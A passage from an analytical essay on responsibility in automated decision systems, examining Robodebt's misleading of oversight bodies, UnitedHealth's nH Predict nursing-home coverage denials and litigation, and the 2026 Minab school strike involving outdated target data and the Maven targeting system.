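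The idea does less to explain why the scheme lasted so long, because complaints reached people who could have ended it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the problem with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had explained the flaw in averaging to Tudge a month earlier. Newspapers also covered the problem heavily. The government's responses show that it had heard the criticism. Tudge improved the letters and the website but would not reconsider averaging, which he thought a Cabinet decision obliged him to carry out. With his approval or at his wish, the department also gave journalists information about recipients who had complained in public. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power.

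### The sealed chapter and the corruption inquiry

Holmes had put her referrals of individuals in a chapter that stayed sealed to protect possible court cases. She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a federal watchdog, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After many complaints, the NACC's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six, and the NACC had to consider the referrals again. It questioned all six and 33 other witnesses in private hearings and published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* on 11 March 2026. The government released the sealed chapter the next day.

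| Person | Post at the time | Sealed chapter (2023) | NACC (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet paper hid averaging and helped to word it | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
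| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet; acted twice to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
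| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | May have known that the Cabinet paper was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

The two inquiries therefore disagree about four of the six people. The NACC came later, heard more evidence and had to decide whether each person's conduct met a legal definition of corruption, so its conclusions about corruption deserve more weight. One allegation against Campbell was that she had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a critical report. The NACC demanded PwC's records, and none showed such an instruction. But an official cleared of corrupt conduct may still have been careless or timid.

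The NACC held that Morrison was entitled to rely on his departments' advice, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. Morrison also argued that ministers must be able to trust what departments tell them on technical matters (AAP's *Grossly disappointing*). This is reasonable as a general rule, because no minister can check every paper. Yet Morrison had signed a brief saying that the law had to change, and a month later he took a paper to Cabinet saying that it did not. Asking his department what had happened in between might have stopped the scheme. He may have acted in good faith, but he was still responsible for asking.

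The findings that Withnell and Wilson deliberately misled others make it hard to describe Robodebt as a case in which nobody in particular was responsible. Division of labour made the deception easier, since each misled a body that was supposed to check but depended on them for the facts. Social Services knew the law but had to rely on Human Services to describe the scheme, and the Ombudsman had to rely on Social Services to describe its own legal advice. If one department had both set the policy and run the computers, Withnell would have had fewer people to mislead, but there might also have been nobody to object.

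Deception explains the start of the scheme better than its survival. An honest Cabinet paper would have had to propose changing the rules retrospectively for people who had already received benefits, and Parliament would probably have resisted. From January 2017, however, the use of averaging was public knowledge. Christian Porter, then the minister for Social Services, knew about it but assumed that someone had settled the legal question, and he never asked to see the advice. In-house lawyers took what Holmes called a "remarkably passive approach", as Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* notes, and left important opinions in draft. Responsibility at this stage really was diffuse, because ministers trusted departments, departments cited the Ombudsman and the Ombudsman trusted departments. They also had a motive for not looking harder, since the government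 had announced savings of $1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained Robodebt, and most of that depended on the scheme.

Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make both problems less likely. Cabinet proposals should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point. Departments should finalise draft advice within three months or record why they haven't, and officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. According to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, the government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

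### The four questions

Parts of the software failed, sometimes deleting income that people had declared or counting the same earnings twice because an employer's name did not match. But averaging worked as its designers intended, and it would have produced false debts even if the software had had no faults. The tax office's yearly totals were correct for taxing people and became misleading only when Human Services used them to judge single fortnights. In that sense Robodebt was an interaction failure like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, except that lawyers had pointed out the mismatch before the scheme began.

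In March 2015 Withnell knew about averaging and the legal objection, and he had a large say in how the Cabinet paper described the scheme. Social Services and its minister had a duty to ensure that benefits followed the law, and they had enough information to ask further questions. The recipients were in the worst position because they had to disprove the debt, often without the necessary records, and had no control over the calculation.

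Divided responsibility helped cause the harm, because Social Services did not follow up its own warning and ministers left the legal question to others. It contributed less than it did at Überlingen, where nobody was trying to hide anything. The problem of many hands is also less severe here than might be expected from the number of participants, since emails and drafts showed who had removed which words.

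The government repaid the money and settled a class action in November 2020, so taxpayers bore the cost. Two public inquiries explained what had happened. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because it saw too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It had brought out the truth about the two officials by using its power to make witnesses answer questions even if they incriminate themselves. Prosecutors cannot use those answers against the witnesses, which made the officials harder to convict.

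## nH Predict: an algorithm and the doctors who sign coverage decisions

Robodebt removed most of the people who had checked the computer's results. By contrast, UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, says a doctor makes every decision to refuse payment for nursing home care on medical grounds. Patients and families suing the company in Minnesota allege that an algorithm called nH Predict makes those decisions in practice. No court has yet decided who is right.

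The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the public health insurance mainly for Americans aged 65 and over, and in these plans the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member to provide its benefits. Each extra day in a nursing home therefore costs the insurer money. Nursing homes that billed Medicare directly, by contrast, made good profits for decades by keeping patients as long as possible, so a shorter stay is not in itself evidence of harm.

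### What nH Predict estimates

In March 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT described nH Predict in a story reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The tool uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of six million earlier patients. It then produces a six-page report with the patient's probable care needs, estimated length of stay and target discharge date.

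The company behind nH Predict began as SeniorMetrix, a small data firm. Tom Scully, who had run Medicare under President George W. Bush, bought it for $6 million and renamed it naviHealth. He offered insurers a deal: naviHealth would manage their members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital and share in any savings. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. By then naviHealth also worked for competing insurers, including Humana.

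An estimate of this kind describes what usually happened to similar people. Some of them will have needed longer than the typical stay, and the estimate can't show whether a new patient will too. Past stays reflect what someone was willing to pay for as well as what patients needed. When Ross and Herman wrote, naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performed in practice.

### The path to a denial

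UnitedHealth Group gave its version of the process in a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. The table combines that account with STAT's description of the appeals.

| Step | What happens | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The patient's doctor and the nursing home judge what care the patient needs | They can supply evidence, but cannot make the insurer pay |
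| Estimate | nH Predict gives an expected length of stay | The care coordinator can set it aside, at least formally |
| Review | A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, collects the records | The coordinator can approve more days or refer the case, but cannot deny it |
| Decision | A naviHealth doctor, called a medical director, reviews the case | The medical director can approve or deny payment |
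| First appeals | The insurer reconsiders, then an outside review organisation does | Either can reverse the denial |
| Hearing | A federal judge hears the case, often months later | The judge can order the insurer to pay |

About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and about 122 medical directors decide the cases that coordinators refer to them. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

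Even on that account, the algorithm has some influence. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay, and after each review they may refer the case to a medical director, who can end coverage. A low estimate could therefore bring a case to a medical director sooner, even if the director never saw the estimate. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

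At least one medical director did cite an estimate from nH Predict. In 2019 the algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer qualified. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Her case shows that the estimate and the decision have not always been kept separate. It cannot show how UnitedHealth's reviewers work today, because Walter had a different insurer and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

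Appeals correct some mistakes, but slowly. UnitedHealth stopped paying for Dolores Millam's nursing home a few days after the date nH Predict had suggested. At the time, she could not put weight on her broken leg, and staff were moving her with a hoist. Her daughter lost two appeals. By the time a judge ordered full payment in November 2020, Millam had gone home and the bill had reached almost $40,000. In *Son of Medicare* (2024), an episode of the podcast An Arm and a Leg about STAT's investigation, one family described getting two days' notice of a denial and 24 hours to appeal, then new denials after they won.

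### How advice becomes a decision

STAT's later reporting suggests how an advisory tool could end up determining coverage. According to the reporters' summary for the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, naviHealth set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who departed from the projections risked dismissal. The target had earlier been 3%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

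For one patient with an estimated stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. But this was an overall target, which leaves more room in any one case. Suppose a coordinator has 100 patients with an average estimate of 17 days, or 1,700 days in total. The margin is 17 days. One patient who develops an infection and stays 17 days longer than predicted uses up the margin, and any further extension has to be offset by another patient staying for less time than predicted.

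If the estimates were right on average and patients left when they were ready, a large group would come close to the target without pressure. The target matters most when patients need more time than the algorithm predicts, but that is when staff should be freest to depart from it. Ending payment on the predicted day would also make the predictions look accurate.

The patients' lawyers allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) that naviHealth evaluated coordinators directly on how closely they followed nH Predict, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. UnitedHealth denies that the tool dictates coverage. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that physicians make the decisions, "not AI", and that nH Predict helps patients and carers plan a recovery (*Judge orders UnitedHealth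 to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

Both descriptions could be partly true. Even without the power to deny care, a coordinator under pressure to meet the target can decline to approve more days and refer the case to the medical director. He then decides a case that reached him because of her target. Whether he also feels pressure depends on how the company evaluates and pays its doctors, which STAT's account of the 1% target does not establish.

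### What the 90% error rate counts

Many news stories and social media posts say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the patients' complaint. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, so he has no obvious reason to play the number down. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

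Take 10,000 denials. If patients appeal 0.2% of them, there are 20 appeals, and a 90% reversal rate means that 18 succeed. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980. The same 18 reversals are compatible with very different error rates, as these invented figures show:

| Out of 10,000 denials | Most denials are right | Most denials are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 500 | 9,000 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal and win | 18 | 18 |
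| Correct denials that patients appeal and lose | 2 | 2 |
| Reversal rate among appeals | 90% | 90% |
| Error rate among all denials | 5% | 90% |

The two rates match in the last column only because wrongly and rightly denied patients there are equally likely to appeal. In reality, people with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would put the true error rate below 90%. But the sickest and most confused patients may be the least able to appeal, even when their cases are strong.

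A reversal is also an imperfect sign of error. A reviewer may see records that the medical director did not have, and Millam's two lost appeals show that a denial can be upheld on appeal and still be wrong. None of these figures measures how many days nH Predict's estimates are off by, which is what "error rate" would normally mean for such a tool.

Potter also reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together turned down 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so roughly 300,000 denials, or about 10% of the total, were reversed. These figures cover every kind of treatment, so they are weak evidence about nH Predict, but they suggest that many patients who could have won never appealed. The 12% appeal rate is also 60 times the 0.2% in the complaint, which makes 0.2% look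 doubtful as a general appeal rate.

### The Senate investigation

*Refusal of Recovery*, published in October 2024 by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives denial rates from the insurers' own documents. In 2020 UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay. It refused 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing homes, its denial rate in 2022 was nine times the rate in 2019, the year naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare.

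The Senate figures concern prior authorization, the approval an insurer gives before a patient enters a facility. They do not measure what happened to most of the patients in the Minnesota case, who were admitted and then lost their coverage. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse admission, and that coordinators stopped using it for any part of prior authorization in May 2023. But a company presentation from January 2022 showed a coordinator using nH Predict to determine the "optimal" place for a hospital patient to go next, which is at least close to a decision about admission.

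UnitedHealthcare was also testing other automation in the same years. In early 2021 it tested a different model, which sped up reviews and produced more denials. According to the minutes of an internal committee, denials increased because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, some of the extra denials corrected mistaken approvals. The figures therefore can't show how much of the rise in the company's denial rate, if any, came from nH Predict. CVS, another large insurer, also began to use AI to reduce spending on nursing homes, yet its denial rate stayed fairly stable.

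The investigators found the pattern troubling whether software or people had produced it. They also found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare group had discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct weak denials early, or to concentrate them on people who were unlikely to appeal. In a follow-up, *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*, Blumenthal (2025) noted that the insurers said these tools did not have final authority over denials. Even without that authority, the tools could still influence the decisions.

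### The lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for his care for almost a year until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, and more patients joined later. The patients' lawyers say that in the other cases where the insurer cut off care already under way, it did so after about 8 to 19 days.

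Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims on 13 February 2025 because federal Medicare law displaces most state law on these plans, and he would have had to judge matters that Congress left to federal rules. He let two claims go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, and did not mention AI. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that Tunheim also excused the patients from completing every stage of appeal, because they had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile.

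The case therefore depends on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a written promise. That is a weak basis for controlling algorithms in general, because an insurer could presumably avoid a similar claim by changing the wording of its plans.

On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the design and use of nH Predict, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors (*Order*, 2026). The company also had to identify the staff involved in denials for 300 patients and the members of its internal AI review board. Elkins refused the patients' request for the source code. She left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later in the case. She wrote that the Senate report had "confirmed"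 a doubling of denials after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict, but she did not make a finding about what caused the increase.

UnitedHealth got an extension until 29 April to produce the documents. In the summer it asked to add a new defence, that customers can't sue to challenge a price regulators have approved. Elkins allowed this on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Three days after that ruling, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026), the company again denied the central allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Until the court does, the claims belong only to the named patients.

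### What a doctor's signature adds

Medicare's rules already require a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review a denial made on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Slashdot's *AI Cannot Be Used To Deny Health Care Coverage* reports that the federal agency that runs Medicare sent insurers a memo about algorithms in February 2024. Under the memo, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must consider the individual patient's condition.

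California has a similar law for the insurers it regulates, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, under which only a licensed physician or other competent professional may deny coverage on medical grounds. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the act as part of a wave of measures against automated denials. State laws of this kind probably do little for Medicare Advantage members, because the federal law that blocked most of the Lokken claims also overrides most state regulation of their plans.

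Rules like these rightly prohibit an insurer from sending out an algorithm's denials that no person has reviewed. But in the process UnitedHealth describes, a doctor already makes the final decision, and the patients' complaint is about what happens before the case reaches the doctor. A ban on denials by software does not prohibit targets that reward coordinators for matching the software's estimates.

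A doctor's signature gives patients and courts a person to question, but it is fair to hold that doctor responsible only if they had the patient's records, enough time to read them, and freedom to disagree without harming their career. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors approved the denials without judging the individual claims. Automation bias could weaken a slower review too, since a doctor may give an algorithm's estimate too much weight even without pressure from managers.

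The Senate investigators recommended stronger rules for the committees that review insurers' coverage practices, so that predictive tools do not unduly influence human reviewers. They warned that doctors and nurses might face pressure to "rubber-stamp" what an algorithm recommended. To detect such pressure, a regulator would need to know how long reviewers spend on a case, how often they reject a referral, and what happens to reviewers who reject unusually many. The documents that Elkins ordered on evaluation, pay and discipline may show what happens to such reviewers at naviHealth.

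### The four questions

No public evidence shows that nH Predict departed from its specification. An estimate can be too short for Walter or Millam and still be a good average for people like them. If the allegations are true, the harm came mainly from how managers made staff use the estimates, which makes the case an interaction failure. If the estimates were too short for most patients, nH Predict was a faulty component as well.

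The medical director had the duty to decide and the formal power to approve more care. The nursing home staff knew the patient best but could not commit the insurer to pay. The coordinator had more information about the patient than the algorithm used, and could extend the stay, but allegedly at some risk to her job. According to STAT, the managers who set the target never had to look at a patient, but they controlled how freely everyone below them could use their judgment.

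It is not yet clear whether divided responsibility helped cause wrongful denials. Dividing the work would have made it easier for managers to press for shorter stays while coordinators referred cases and doctors signed the denials. But if managers knowingly punished staff for giving patients the time they needed, that was a decision by identifiable people rather than a result of diffused responsibility.

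Judges decided that Walter's and Millam's insurers should have paid, but the rulings came long after the two women needed the money. Patients who never appealed got nothing back. The Senate investigators published the denial rates, but no court has found that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. No manager or medical director has faced a penalty over nH Predict.

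## AI-supported targeting and the school strike in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile attack killed more than 150 people at the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. According to unnamed US officials, the school was on the American target list because an intelligence database still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. The US military was also using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence data and proposes targets. Commanders had to approve each strike, just as naviHealth's doctors had to sign each denial, and in both cases people disagree about how much the software contributed. Less evidence is available about Minab because the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

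### The school and the base

The base belonged to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and was a lawful target. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, reports that the school building was once part of the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two. The school had three public entrances, a sports field marked out on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A satellite image from December 2025 seems to show many people playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

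Weapons experts who examined pictures of the fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Just Security reports three. It says that after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the second hit that room. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images that appear to show one direct hit on the school and at least six inside the naval compound.

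There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, a blog post by Shalev (2026), reports that Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, gave a figure of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. It also cites a count of 157 by independent investigators. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a republished CNN story, gives 182 in its summary but the state media's figure of 168 in its text. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in the Minab strike and another strike that killed 22. That leaves at least 156 for Minab, which matches the prosecutor's figure, so the mission may have relied on him.

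### What Washington has acknowledged

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the preliminary finding with two sources of its own. Both newspapers' sources were anonymous.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In June he said that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, came closest to an admission on the record. On 19 May he said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. As of September the administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor published any findings, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes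 in Iran strikes*.

One of CNN's sources said the military knew within days that old intelligence was the problem, but the official inquiry has moved much more slowly. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that it was in its final stages in mid-June. A month later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said the inquiry had sat for months with a military command while leaders held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Without that review, investigators could establish whose missile hit the school but would struggle to explain why anyone had aimed it there. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon still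 had not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

The UN mission, a panel of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, published its own findings in September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. It concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building itself, which rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base. The White House dismissed the report as the work of an unserious council. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, Shalev reports, so it presumably never saw the American target file.

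### From database entry to missile

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander decides, units carry out the strike, and analysts assess the result. In Just Security's view, the Minab strike went wrong in the second phase, when staff must confirm that each target is lawful and that the data about it are current.

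The table sets that doctrine beside what unnamed officials have told reporters.

| Link | Who was meant to check the entry | What officials or reporters describe | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the list of potential targets | The entry still labelled the school as part of the base | Who last reviewed it, and when |
| Target list | Central Command's targeting officers | They drew up coordinates from the old entry without checking it against current images | Whether anyone looked at this building separately from the base |
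| Maven | The officers using it | It supported the first day's strikes | Whether this entry passed through it, and whether users saw a warning |
| Legal review | A military lawyer | No account of this review has emerged | What material the lawyer had |
| Approval | The commander | Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Which commanders, and whether they knew about this entry |
| Launch | Everyone planning or carrying out the attack | US Navy ships fired the Tomahawks | Whether anyone reassessed the target after the first hit |

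The DIA was responsible for keeping its entries current, but Central Command's officers, its lawyers and the approving commander shared responsibility for verifying the target. Several checks add little, however, if they all rely on the same entry. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval building is a lawful target without checking whether the building is still naval.

According to CNN's sources, two military databases showed warnings that entries on Iranian targets needed updating before use, but senior commanders went ahead anyway for the sake of "expediency". Yuan adds that Pentagon leaders had been pressing junior officers for targets since the last stage before the war. Analysts were short of time, so they first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that could threaten American forces directly. They left many lower-ranked entries unchanged,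 including some that were ten years old.

Checking the mobile targets first made sense because a launcher can move within an hour, although a building's use can also change. Leaving the other entries until later did not oblige anyone to strike them before they were checked. If the sources are right, the decisive step was to strike places that the military's own records marked as unchecked. However, the sources are anonymous, and some may have reasons to shift the blame from analysts to commanders.

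### What Maven does

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to recognise people and vehicles in images and video. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early use in Syria in October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and the survivor, a farm labourer called Barakat, lost an arm. He said he and the two men, who were his friends, were driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

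The present Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the company Palantir, brings intelligence from many sources into one platform that staff also use for command and control. O'Connor reports that, with its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month.

The attack on the school in Minab came in the opening hour of the war, so any checking of its entry on the target list almost certainly took place before the fighting began. The time available in those earlier weeks therefore matters more than the first day's pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. No one could check a target properly in 86 seconds, but many people can work on different targets at once, and staffs prepare the first day of a war in advance. The rate fell to roughly 400 a day for the rest of the month, which suggests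 that much of the first day's list was ready beforehand.

### Machine, people or pace

Some critics blamed AI almost at once. In the most careful version of this account, software made an existing error look more reliable. Just Security argues that if Maven took in old DIA labels without checking them, it may have "laundered" a mistake into the strike plan in this way. That would be a form of automation bias, with officers trusting an entry more because it appeared in a modern system. But the same analysis notes that officials thought an AI error unlikely.

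Former military officials blamed the strike on human analysts, who they said had overlooked clear signs that the building was a school, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site Semafor. An earlier case supports their account. In 1999, long before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

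A third explanation is the number of targets and the pressure to produce them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. Their approval then becomes a formality, as it can when programmers accept AI-written code faster than they can read it. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

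These accounts are compatible. On present evidence, the second best explains where the error came from, and the third best explains why it went uncorrected. The first has the least evidence, since nobody has shown publicly that the school's entry went through Maven. The software may still have contributed indirectly, because a headquarters that can process more targets a day needs more entries, and old entries are the quickest to find. If so, "human error" would be an incomplete description, because the errors would include a decision to work faster than the available data could support.

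Maven's logs could settle much of this. They should show whether the system proposed or ranked the building, and whether its users could see the databases' warnings. If users saw the warnings and carried on, the software had displayed them as it should. If the warnings were lost when data moved between systems, an interface failed. Records of how long reviewers spent on each entry, and how many targets they rejected, would test the claim that checking was nominal. The DIA's file would show when anyone last looked at the building.

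Researchers would also need to compare strikes prepared with and without Maven to know whether it makes such errors more or less common. Shabibi argues that no evidence supports the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That is a fair reply to its advocates, but civilian deaths could also rise after the military introduces AI because it strikes more often or in more crowded places.

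The public first blamed the people at the controls for the crashes of flight 447 and the Uber test car, but after Minab some of the blame fell on the machine. This reverses the moral crumple zone, because software can absorb blame that belongs to whoever chose the data and set the pace, and nobody can punish software or make it pay compensation. The military has not made this excuse, however. Its officials played down the role of AI, while mostly its critics emphasised it.

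### The duty to verify a target

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a label that was correct in 2013 is not enough. In cases of doubt, attackers must presume that a school is civilian.

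Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law, which binds it anyway. Under American practice, a commander who acts on a reasonable, good-faith belief has complied, since nobody can act on information they don't have.

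Which precautions are feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions. A pilot under fire can check very little, but at Minab the target was a fixed building, the attack was planned, and ordinary satellite images showed the change. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and this is hard to rebut. Commanders chose how many places to strike, which weakens any defence the military might argue on the grounds that its analysts could not recheck thousands of entries in time. If a shortage of analysts made checking infeasible, lengthening the target list would weaken the duty to everyone at the listed sites, which can't be the rule's purpose.

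Lawyers apply the same duty when software helps to select the targets. Just Security holds that nobody can delegate verification to an algorithm, and that an officer, a lawyer or a commander must remain accountable at the point of approval. Officers may use Maven's output as evidence, but they would need to know where the data came from and how old they are to rely on it reasonably. Software could also make the duty stricter, because a tool that compared each old label with a recent image would make some checks feasible that analysts once had no time for. But Lewis told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

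Article 57 also requires "constant care" throughout an attack. If three missiles did hit the school, it matters whether anyone reconsidered the target after the first or the ship had fired all three on a fixed programme.

### Command responsibility

Military lawyers dispute the claim that learning machines leave a responsibility gap. They argue that commanders are responsible for how a force uses its weapons and tools because they can order more checks, approve fewer targets or stop using a system. Like Thompson's executives, commanders can be responsible without having predicted the particular error. This argument is strong for Minab, because outdated data are a familiar problem and no evidence has emerged that Maven behaved in a way nobody could have predicted.

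As a rule of criminal law, command responsibility is narrower. It makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Just Security doubts that it applies here, because a commander would have to know of the violation or consciously disregard information that clearly indicated it. However, the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, reserves that test for civilian superiors. For a military commander, it is enough that he or she should have known. The larger obstacle is that a subordinate must have committed a crime, and an honest mistake about a target may not be one. A commander who personally approved the strike would in any case answer directly for that decision.

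Whether anyone committed a crime depends on what they had in mind. *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a war crime requires intent and knowledge, and that an error in a database falls well short. The UN mission thought recklessness was enough for the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. As Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes it, the US struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". (An early version of that story also said that the US had relied on intelligence about a senior commander at the site. The corrected version, Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, refers to the nearby naval complex instead.)

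The warnings that CNN described are relevant to this disagreement. A commander who ignored a general warning that many entries were out of date took a risk with whatever stood at those places, which fits the mission's word "reckless". That commander did not necessarily know that one of them was a school. Only a specific warning about this building would bring the case near the stricter standard.

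A more realistic charge under American law is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone had a duty to verify the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out, either on purpose or through negligence. They would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. But the article covers only people in uniform. If civilian leaders at the Pentagon created the pressure for more targets, a court-martial could punish the officers who gave in to it but not those leaders.

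### The four questions

The DIA's entry described a school as part of a naval base, although doctrine requires current data. If data count as a component, that component failed. The missile apparently hit the building its operators had aimed at. It is not known whether Maven met its specification. If CNN's sources are right, the warning attached to the databases worked, so the old entry alone does not explain the strike.

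Targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander shared the duty to verify the target. The commander could have removed it from the list, and images showing a school were available, though apparently nobody in the chain had compared them with the target's entry. According to CNN, some senior commanders had both the duty to verify the target and the power to remove it, and they knew that the data were unreliable, even if they did not know about the school. If so, responsibility was much more concentrated than one would expect from the number of people in the chain.

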